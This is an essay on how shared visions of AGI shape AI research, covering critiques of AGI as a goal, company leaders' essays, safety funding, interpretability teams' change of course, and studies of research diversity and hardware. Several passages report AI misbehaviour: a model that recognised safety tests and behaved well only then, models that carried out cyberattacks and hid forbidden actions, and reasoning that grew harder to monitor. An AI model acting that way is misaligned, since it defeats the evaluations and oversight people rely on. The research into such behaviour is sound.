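Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI makes a poor "north star", or guiding goal, for AI research. They describe six traps, or obstacles to choosing good research goals. The field already had these problems, but they think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

People who use the same word tend to assume they agree, which creates what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call an "illusion of consensus". Two laboratories may both say they are building AGI when one wants profits and the other wants to solve puzzles, so the field never has the argument about goals that it needs. But a shared word doesn't have to prevent that argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite privacy and fairness as contested ideas that people have continued to debate usefully, and they credit some supporters of AGI with setting out the disagreements openly.

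Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that a vague goal is "supercharging bad science" because it encourages claims that no experiment could refute. In one of their examples, researchers built a model that linked objects to their wider visual context and treated this as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether it resembled human imagination. The criticism of that claim is fair, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't compare papers that aim at AGI with papers that don't, so they haven't shown that the goal makes the science worse.

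"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a goal as purely technical when it contains choices about what matters. Universal intelligence is one of the paper's examples, and the tiny weight it gives the hospital ward illustrates such a choice. A theorist could answer that every measure leaves something out, and that nobody has proposed using this one to award grants.

A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or rewards make a goal popular even though it has little merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's argument that interest in neural networks revived because suitable chips happened to be available. They object to economic definitions of AGI because a goal can be profitable without being good science or good for society. An economist would probably reply that people pay for what they find useful, so profit is some evidence of merit. That evidence is weaker where the people with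 the greatest needs have little money.

"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. A laboratory that promises a general system can put off deciding what the system is for. A hospital could then buy a general model before anyone has worked out what a triage nurse needs from it. The laboratory can even put off deciding what "general" means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and performance that surprises people. But putting off decisions about purpose has often worked well. Developers trained language models to predict text, for example, and found that the models could also translate, summarise and write programs.

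Finally, "normalized exclusion" leaves people who will live with AI, and experts from other fields, with little say in its goals. In one case, image-recognition software from large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after it became known. Developers also promise to replace experts in many professions without consulting them much, and few universities can afford the computing power that AGI research uses. These problems are serious, but the image-recognition software was a specialised product, not an attempt at AGI. Governments could also give universities more computing power without anyone abandoning AGI as a goal.

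Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more people help choose them. They admit that a better definition of AGI might be enough, but reject that option mainly because people often want AGI to serve as a single vision for the whole field, and because the term now has so many utopian and dystopian associations that careful wording won't remove them. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is hard to oppose, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and the heads of the AI companies say they are already pursuing it.

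### Two essays by company leaders

In autumn 2024, two of those company heads published essays about the future on their personal websites. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words), and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Neither essay announced a product or a technical result. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that the essays turn a vision of the future into authority over it.

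Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines what a text includes, what it leaves out and which things its wording makes seem natural. After reading each essay separately, Barkett compared them and looked for features that survived the differences in style, since Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a cautious scientist. There were four:

- Both writers distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who behave like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness.
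- AGI appears as the place where history was heading anyway. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up the technical history in three words, "deep learning worked".
- Each writer admits to a risk and carries on as before. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- The imagined future needs somebody to build AGI, but the essays don't mention investors, revenue or competitors.

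Barkett objects that "deep learning worked" leaves out the investments and rival approaches behind the result. That is true, but the phrase is still a good short summary of what happened after AlexNet.

Amodei's passage on biology matters most for research funding. He guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. A funder who believed this would have a reason to fund general AI before research on any particular disease, because the AI would later speed up work on all diseases. Amodei also lists five things that would slow progress however intelligent the AI was, including the need for data and the speed of the physical world. Barkett thinks the list mostly serves to make the predictions look carefully calculated. This seems a little harsh, since a funder could use the list to decide that laboratories and clinical trials will need more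 money too.

Barkett considers a simpler explanation, that the essays are rational signals to people with money and power. Talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high, and talk of curing disease makes regulators friendlier. Barkett accepts this as a partial explanation, but argues that the essays also help create the role of humanity's trusted guide to the future, which the two men then occupy. Both explanations predict the same essays, so separating them would require evidence about readers, such as whether officials began to consult the companies on questions far outside computing.

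Barkett acknowledges having no such evidence and describes the essays as attempts, possibly unsuccessful, to establish an imaginary. The sample is also only two texts, and Amodei could have borrowed from Altman's essay, which came out first. Barkett thinks competitors had good reasons to sound different, but concedes that companies in a young industry can also gain by telling the same story. "Compulsory" is therefore a strong word for the pattern. A useful test would be a company in the same position whose leader felt no need to write such an essay, but Barkett found none in quite that position.

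### What the goal has achieved

Critics of AGI need to account for the success of the research. By late 2026, general-purpose models had solved major open problems in mathematics and computer science, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Most of these results came after Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published their paper. If funders had followed its advice ten years earlier and spread computing power evenly over many specific goals, the results would probably have come later, and some might not have come at all.

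A vague goal can also help people work together. Specialists in language, vision and robotics used to have separate methods and conferences, and the idea of a general system gave them a reason to work on the same models. They didn't need to agree on what AGI was as long as they agreed on the next step. This is an advantage over the remedy of setting many specific goals, under which each group might have built its own small system.

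The vision of AGI probably helped attract money and people to language models, though no one knows whether a company that wanted only to build the best possible text predictor would have raised as much money. But it did not give laboratories a specific next step. Moore's law coordinated chipmakers because it gave them numbers and dates, and the idea of AGI gives neither. Laboratories relied instead on scaling laws, which predicted roughly how much better a larger model would be.

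The mathematical results settle part of the argument, because nobody can now reasonably say that general-purpose AI is an empty promise, or that researchers must specify each task in advance to make progress on it. The charge of generality debt is weakest in fields such as mathematics, where people had already stated the problems precisely and could check the answers.

Some fields still have to define what would count as a solution. Mathematicians know what a solution to a problem would look like when they pose it, but nobody has stated what a good explanation would be for a tired nurse on a night shift. A more capable model might help find out, and could certainly write a triage program faster, but somebody would still have to watch nurses on the ward and ask them which mistakes they could live with. The success of general AI makes such research easier in some ways, and perhaps more urgent,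 since hospitals will be buying these systems, but it doesn't show that the research was unnecessary.

### Research against a catastrophe

Fear of AGI can also direct research. People who hold this fear expect AI systems to become more capable than humans at nearly everything. If such a system pursued aims that conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it, and they would get no second attempt. In their view, researchers therefore have to learn to control these systems before they exist, and problems that people can correct after they appear, such as a biased hiring program, become secondary.

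The case for prioritizing research on the dangers of general AI depends largely on the size of the imagined loss. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any present harm. Opponents usually dispute the 1% estimate or doubt that research on today's models will help control very different ones. They can also point out that present harms are certain and their victims identifiable.

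An expected danger, like a promise, can become an obligation with a deadline. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. As with OpenAI's research intern, the company both set the goal and judged the result, but it did at least compare its findings with those of the outsiders, a test it could have failed.

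People who worry about AI worry about different things. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps, looking at what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role science has, and how much people can still do about it.

| Camp and text | The future | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | AI beyond human ability wipes out humanity | Create an international "off switch" and halt or strictly control development |
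| Accelerationism: *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Build faster and resist regulation |
| Critical AI scholarship: the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | AI deepens existing inequality unless communities take charge | Do research with the people affected, pay them, and refuse to build harmful systems |

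Each camp would choose different research. DAIR wants communities to help write the research questions, and Andreessen rejects the idea that safety concerns should slow anyone down. MIRI has the most extreme fear of general AI, but that fear doesn't lead to the largest research programme. If nobody is likely to learn how to control such systems in time, stopping them makes more sense than studying them. Companies that expect a serious but manageable danger have more reason to hire safety researchers.

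Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are determinists, who think the future is fixed unless people do what the camp recommends. This stretches the word, since an engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse unless we repair it isn't a determinist. Their better point is that such warnings leave out middle courses. They see the same habit in government policy, such as a 2023 American order that singled out AI models by how much computation their training used. They admit they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and with only one text per camp, they can't say how many people in each camp would agree with its manifesto.

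### Who does safety research, and on what

AI safety became a field in the mid-2010s, drawing on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk. AI ethics developed alongside it, from earlier work on the social effects of algorithms and from documented harms. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and the criticism that followed. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), were among those who criticized the safety field's close ties to three overlapping movements: effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and rationalism, which tries to improve how people reason. Critics said these ties led people in the field to think alike and exclude outsiders.

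Money strengthened the ties, because predictions of catastrophe influenced what effective altruists funded, as Oldenburg and Papyshev note. This explains a good deal about how the field began, but less about the field in 2026, when large companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also employ safety researchers. A shared background also does not make a group wrong. AI systems have since carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, roughly the kind of behaviour the early safety researchers warned about.

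It is hard to establish how much money goes to each safety topic, partly because companies do much of the work in-house. Headcounts are a rough substitute. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on "pragmatic interpretability", which applies knowledge of models' inner workings to immediate safety problems. In a 2025 introduction to an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, Wiblin wrote that the number of people researching how models work inside had grown from a handful to hundreds in five years. Such counts depend heavily on who is included, and they don't reflect that a researcher at a company may use far more computing power than one at a university.

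Studies of how AI affects people are much rarer, although the field exists to protect people. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why. The survey covered 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 who work on values. Respondents from all four groups agreed that research with human participants is valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less than the others and collaborated less with other disciplines.

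The main obstacles were time, funding and access to participants. Some researchers also met resistance from mentors or institutions, or preferred the methods they had learned. One interviewee complained that people have an "obsession with a single metric", such as an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100. Researchers often use a language model to simulate how people would react because this is quicker and cheaper than asking them.

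Bo and colleagues give a good example of the risk. Researchers in explainable AI spent years building methods on the assumption that explanations would help people work with AI. When others tested that assumption, explanations sometimes made people rely too much on the AI and make worse decisions. The computer scientist with the triage program had hoped to learn this sort of thing on the wards.

Fear of superhuman AI doesn't explain all of this. Lack of time and money would hold back human studies even if nobody had ever heard of AGI, and researchers can't interview people about a system that doesn't exist. The survey is also biased, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and the interviewees probably already liked human research. Still, the lack of funding also needs explaining, and funders who expect a catastrophe from future systems have less reason to pay for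 a long study of present users.

Rich companies can do such studies when they want to. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that interviews users, and nearly 81,000 people took part in its study of what people want and fear from AI. All were users of the company's own product who accepted an invitation, so we can learn little from the study about patients whose nurses use AI, or about people who avoid it. But it suggests that access to participants, one of the scarce resources in the survey, is much less scarce for a company with a popular product.

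### The interpretability team that changed course

A change at Anthropic is a harder case, because the researchers explained their decision publicly and several explanations fit. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its answers. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which the field's founders compared this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. If it succeeded completely, people could inspect a model for dangerous aims instead of relying on its answers.

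Anthropic's interpretability team had for years sought a complete explanation of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, but a complete explanation is no longer its main aim.

The team may have dropped the old method because it now expects superhuman AI sooner. A method that needs fifteen years is no use to a team that thinks superhuman AI could arrive in a few. Or the method may have proved too hard, in which case the team would have dropped it even if it expected AGI in 2060.

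Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the same change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) give both reasons for it. They consider AGI within two to five years likely enough that they value work that pays off in that time. But they also write that they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and that the progress of ambitious interpretability had disappointed them.

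Their disappointment was mostly with the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on these networks, and at first it measured how accurately they reproduced the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough.

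The team then tried the tool on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but did worse than much simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

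Nanda's favourite example of a simple method came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In safety tests, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it recognised the tests. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on one prompt that suggested a test and another that suggested a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model was running. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team had fixed a broken safety test with one pair of prompts and only a partial understanding of the model. They did this in 2025, so they were doing short-term safety work well before they announced the change.

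Other evidence also points to problems with the older methods. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found significant brain activity because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to similar results in AI, where several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing because their connections are still random. Méloux and colleagues don't think researchers should give up, and want to repair the methods with better statistics.

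Lindsey's reasons partly support the second reading, since he writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into words is going better. But he puts present problems first. Models have misbehaved, and investigators need to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. The company found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A team with those problems would have reason to change course whatever it believed about AGI.

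Some people think the change is a mistake. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and good results on tasks, because scores end up determining which work survives. It adds that a tool meant to put a model's activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had. The first argument is close to what Koch and Peterson say about benchmarks. Nanda and colleagues reasonably answer that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it.

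Nick Cammarata, who helped start this line of research and now works at the start-up Goodfire, disputes that networks are so hard to understand. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread a few early examples and concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. That belief led them to tools such as sparse autoencoders. Cammarata instead examined the neurons directly. In an older image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense, but after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of them did. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% had one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity were counted separately. A project that Cammarata began at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

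Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. As testingthewaters points out, it's unclear whether the finding holds for the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. Even if researchers know what each neuron responds to, they still have much to learn about how millions of them combine to produce a lie.

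If Cammarata is right, though, the second reading needs correcting. Researchers would have given up on complete explanations because one method failed, even though the goal might still be achievable. Similarly, researchers in the 1960s who couldn't train neural networks with several layers mostly stopped looking for a way to do it.

OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that short timelines don't fully explain which research gets pursued. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that the company had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI expects powerful AI at least as soon as most people do, so its interest suggests that a short timeline doesn't rule out studying networks in depth if the work looks likely to succeed.

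On balance, the failure of older methods best explains why both teams gave up on complete explanations, and current problems with models explain most of what Anthropic's team chose to do instead. Expectations about the future probably mattered most for how long the teams were willing to wait. Nanda and colleagues wanted results within about ten years, and a year later Lindsey was writing about a period of 6 to 18 months. If Cammarata's findings hold for Anthropic's own models and the team still doesn't return to seeking complete explanations, the belief that little time is left will look like a much better explanation for its change of aim than it does now.

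## Whether imaginaries explain more than money and ambition

Interviews can help explain why one team changed course, but nobody can interview a whole field. Showing that shared visions steer research in general therefore requires arguing that the money would have gone elsewhere if people had pictured the future differently.

Suppose a research council pays for a neural network that sorts hospital patients and turns down our computer scientist's readable rules. Anyone who blames a national vision of AI for that decision has to claim roughly this:

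1. The evidence at the time didn't clearly favour the neural network.
2. Profit and careers didn't already favour it.
3. The officials held the vision before they decided, and used it in deciding.
4. With the same incentives and a different vision, they would have decided differently.

The last claim is almost the conclusion itself. The others support it by ruling out rival explanations, so the argument fails if the list leaves one out.

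The evidence was unclear, as it nearly always is, but a council with one grant to give can decide on a slight preference. If its reviewers think there is a 55% chance that the network will prove more useful, the network gets all the money, and no shared vision is needed to explain the decision. Visions are a more convincing explanation where nobody had results to compare, as when British and American officials responded to Japan's computer plan.

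Incentives are harder to rule out, since a sceptic can find somebody who gains from almost any decision. But "ambition" can equally explain why a researcher follows the fashion and why another defies it to make a name. An economic explanation is a serious rival only if the sceptic specifies which project the incentives favoured and why.

A vision can come before a decision without influencing it. But even a vision that officials don't believe can affect applicants, who respond to the wording of a funding call, as our computer scientist did.

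The claim about a different vision faces a problem philosophers call overdetermination. Profit and a vision might each have been enough to get neural networks funded, in which case neural networks would have been funded even without the vision. The strong claim would then be false, though the vision may still have changed how much people spent, or how soon.

### What companies pay for

If money explains the research agenda, companies should study different things from universities. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) tested this on 1.84 million papers posted to a public repository by August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, used software to sort the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics, and measured how diverse the topics were.

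One of their measures combines each topic's share of the research with the distance between topics, so a field split between two kinds of neural network counts as less diverse than one split between neural networks and logic. If all topics are equally far apart, the measure comes down to:

diversity = 1 − (sum of the squared shares)

This is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics. If three topics make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the papers, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34.

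By this measure, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, as people tried deep learning on new problems. It stopped diversifying around 2017, but "narrowing" is a strong word for that change. A second measure, of how evenly research is spread over topics, showed a similar pattern. A third, which ignores how many papers each topic has, showed a different one.

The comparison with companies fits the economic explanation better. Larger sets of papers usually cover more topics, so Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, while universities did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

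The difference was less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them in 18 ways, adjusting for how much each published, and found a statistically significant effect of being a company in only five of the comparisons. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. These universities also collaborate most with companies. The companies may have influenced them, or both may have hired people with the same interests.

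Companies can also change a field without changing any researcher's views. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose work already suits it and does not interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more, get promoted and train more students, so their approach spreads. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded a lot of research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar.

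*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a neighbouring field. About half of the papers had industry ties, and these ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Some critics of platforms may have refused company money. But industrial selection is a problem for anyone who studies imaginaries, since a field could end up sharing a vision only because funders gave grants to the people who already held it.

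Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) traced funding more directly in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, using the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers funded by large technology companies rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Language and computer vision accounted for 58% of the company-funded papers.

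| Who the paper thanks for funding | Number of papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | 4,801 | 86 |
| Only public or non-profit funders | 25,190 | 44 |
| Nobody | 19,820 | 10 |

The citation gap is large, but companies may be good at choosing researchers who would have been cited anyway. They also release widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, and people cite the papers that introduce them. Gnewuch and Ruas call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers exceeded the average by even more when citing their own group. Company-funded papers also directed 77% of their citations to ten fields, only slightly more than publicly funded papers (75%) and unfunded ones (72%).

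About half of the papers had public or charitable funding and no company money, so direct company grants can't explain most of what university researchers study. However, acknowledgements undercount company influence because they often leave out free computing time, and a company's own staff may not list their salaries as funding.

### Why a fall in diversity doesn't show its cause

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that large language models went from almost nothing to the biggest topic at leading AI conferences within three years, with about 1,300 papers in 2025. But companies sell language models, the models work, and governments have built visions of the future around them. Any of these could explain the rise, so the paper counts can't show whether shared visions caused it.

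Diversity can also fall while every topic grows. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers, split 50, 30 and 20 between three topics. Years later it publishes 1,000, split 800, 100 and 100. Diversity has fallen from 0.62 to 0.34, even though the two smaller topics have grown from 30 and 20 papers to 100 each. Whether those topics have been neglected depends on how much work they needed.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes an apparent loss of diversity in health and life sciences that became steeper after 2022, but much of it came from journals' efforts to standardise the format of papers. When the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the trend looked much more like the flat lines for physics and mathematics.

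Published papers also leave out the research that people tried to publish and couldn't. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering, notes that without records of submissions and acceptances, nobody can tell from its figures whether AI papers pushed out other work.

### Did deep learning win because it worked?

Researchers saw that deep learning recognised images and speech better than any other method, which may be enough to explain its rise without money or visions. Most of them had considered deep networks impractical before 2012, so an existing shared vision can hardly have led the field to adopt them.

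In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences between 2003 and 2012, to see what happened to those who stayed with their old research and those who moved away from it. Software scored each scientist's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the meaning of their new papers with that of their earlier ones.

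After 2012, scientists who scored ten points higher for staying published about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences, adjusting for their collaborators and recent record. But their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations than others from the same conference and year.

That penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. A slow start would be roughly expected if deep learning had to prove itself on one problem after another, but also if the number of deep-learning researchers grew steadily and they mostly cited each other. Bao and colleagues checked whether the penalty arose because persistent scientists worked on unpopular topics. When they compared only papers on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth, so unpopular topics explained a small part of it.

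Bao and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause. When they matched 926 pairs of scientists with similar records before 2013, the more persistent ones still published more, but the difference in citations could have been due to chance. The score measures how far scientists moved from their earlier work, regardless of what they moved to, so someone who left one unfashionable subject for another would count as adaptable. Citations measure how much attention other researchers paid to the work, which is not quite the same as whether it succeeded.

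The study also gives reason to doubt that career ambition alone explains the change. A university that counted papers would have rewarded scientists for staying, while one that counted citations would have rewarded them for moving, so an ambitious scientist's best choice depended on what their employer valued. The most prolific scientists moved least.

A different objection concerns what "worked" means. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the components of deep learning by 1989, but ordinary processors were bad at running it. These processors carry out complicated instructions in sequence and receive data through a narrow channel. A neural network needs enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which a machine can do in parallel.

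Graphics chips, which engineers had developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at training neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Symbolic AI had earlier benefited from similar luck. Researchers could easily write rules in LISP and Prolog, the field's most popular programming languages, but struggled to build neural networks in them.

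Hooker worries that chips designed for neural networks now make other ideas more expensive to try. One example is the capsule network, a design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together and to recognise the object when it is turned around. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised chips. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million to develop in 2020 and took two or three years, so few people could have built one just to find out whether capsule networks were any good. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about the transformer, the design behind most language models. Popularity can have the same effect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a fashionable method gets more tuning than its rivals.

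These are good reasons to doubt that the winning method was the best possible one, but they don't help the case for imaginaries much, because nobody invented graphics chips in pursuit of a shared vision of thinking machines. A funder might also reply that, for most purposes, a method that works on available hardware is better than one that would need something else. Hooker concedes that it is hard to say which ideas would have succeeded with different hardware.

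Neural networks no longer depend on luck for suitable hardware, because companies now design chips for them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can shape hardware as well as be shaped by it, and that chip design follows the field's dominant approach. Hooker says a chip is worth making only if it will be used for more than three years, so its builders have to form some view of what AI will look like by then.

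### How investors decide without knowing the odds

The German sociologist Jens Beckert thinks this is true of most investment in new technology, and it is the best answer to the claim that profit explains everything. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and could bring in $20 billion. If it has a 10% chance of success, its expected revenue is $2 billion and an investor should back it. If the chance is 1%, the expected revenue is only $200 million and the investor should stay away. The desire for profit is the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on the chance of success, which nobody knows.

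The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Beckert (2011), in *Imagined Futures*, argues that under uncertainty people act on "fictional expectations". He means that they choose a picture of the future that seems plausible and act as if it were true, not that they lie or daydream. Calculations still matter, but partly as what Beckert calls "tranquilizers", which let people justify a decision and stop worrying about it.

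Investors also have to guess what other investors will believe. Someone who doubts that AI will transform medicine may still buy shares in a medical AI company if they expect enough other people to buy, so a shared story is useful even to people who don't believe it.

In *Uncertain Futures*, Beckert and Bronk (2019) consider the objection that rich and powerful people choose the stories told about the future. They answer that people's interests depend on how they imagine the future. For instance, states disagree about what they want from the Arctic, and forecasts and images of the region's future help form those wishes.

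This answer is half right. A company wants to make money however it imagines the future, so that interest doesn't come from a vision. But the company can't act on the interest until it has some idea of where the money will be. If so, it's a mistake to treat profit and visions as competing explanations, and claim 2 in the argument requires too much. The incentives may favour neural networks only because investors already imagine a future in which they are widely used.

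The argument shows that investors need some picture of the future, but it doesn't explain why they chose this one. They can also avoid choosing by putting a little money into twenty start-ups with incompatible plans. Uncertainty also shrinks as a technology matures. Someone investing in language models in 2018 had almost no evidence to go on. In 2026 investors could look at billions of dollars in sales, though the largest spending plans still depended on customers who didn't yet exist.

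An investor's picture of the future also doesn't have to be an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense, since a fund manager only needs to imagine customers. Beckert and Bronk liken fictional expectations to sociotechnical imaginaries because both come from public stories, but that resemblance doesn't make every business plan an imaginary.

They also warn that agreement carries a risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, major banks relied on similar risk models, so when the models failed, nearly everyone was wrong at once. A shared picture of AI helps chipmakers, laboratories and investors plan together, but if the picture is wrong, few people will have been working on alternatives.

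### Motives that are neither profit nor career

So far the rivals have been money, careers and merit, but people also fund research for reasons that don't fit any of these.

National prestige and security are the most familiar of these motives. Klinger and colleagues think the idea of a global AI race pushes governments to support whatever technology is ahead today, because the benefits of alternatives may come late or go to another country. If so, national rivalry would usually favour the same research that companies do, which makes national and commercial motives very hard to tell apart. Companies can seek prestige too. Hooker notes that they built specialised computers for chess, at a time when such machines were rarely worth building, because they wanted the publicity of beating a human champion. The clearest cases of a national motive would be projects that no company would pay for,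 such as finding hidden nuclear material.

Some researchers simply want to build a mind, an aim older than any AI company. It is more than a private ambition, because teachers pass it on to students. It has also guided technical choices. In the early 1980s a group of researchers argued from the biology of the brain that neural networks would need many simple processors working at once. Engineers built some such machines over the next fifteen years, but Hooker recounts that they failed commercially because they had no mass market. The idea turned out to be right, but anyone judging it by sales would have dropped it in the 1990s.

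The AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum takes comfort from this history. In an interview that Klinger and colleagues quote, he said he hoped his own work might eventually succeed as back-propagation had, but thought it could take "another couple decades". Researchers like him are evidence that money doesn't determine everyone's choice of problem. There may be few of them, however, and they still need funding for their salaries.

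A field's reward system may also explain which problems researchers pursue. Bao and colleagues review research which suggests that grant panels tend to mark down unusual proposals, while journals sometimes favour unusual papers. No individual chose these rules, and people can follow them without any picture of the future. But the rules can change. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a deep learning conference that quickly became one of the most important in the field. Over the next decade, the topics at NeurIPS and ICML became more like those at ICLR. The founders had a vision and built an institution around it, as Jasanoff's definition requires, but they did so just after AlexNet had given other researchers a good reason to take deep learning seriously.

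People have also funded research out of moral conviction, most clearly when effective altruists began funding work on AI safety. Religious hope may motivate people similarly. Beckert cites the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who thought Christians who hope for holiness already enjoy a little of it. People who expect AI to end disease or poverty might get the same kind of satisfaction in advance, which would help them persist through years of failure. But gamblers enjoy anticipation too, so persistence alone doesn't show that someone has a mission.

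*Socio Technical Imaginaries of the Future among AI Pioneers (2005 – 2025)* examined how people nominated for *TIME*'s lists of influential figures in AI talk about the future. It used software to identify topics and emotional tone in their TED talks and podcast interviews. Most of the talk was optimistic and about business and industrial progress, though some speakers were more ambivalent and raised ethical or existential worries. White and Asian men with advanced degrees tended to be more enthusiastic, while women, Black and Brown speakers and people with less formal education were more critical.

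The economic explanation predicts the emphasis on business, especially from founders who want to reach investors. The social differences suggest that money doesn't explain everything, but they may partly reflect people's jobs, if more of the critics work for universities or campaigning groups. *TIME* also chose people who had already become influential. Testing whether their visions helped them succeed would require comparing them with people who had equally bold visions in 2005 but did not become influential.

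### Evidence that could separate the explanations

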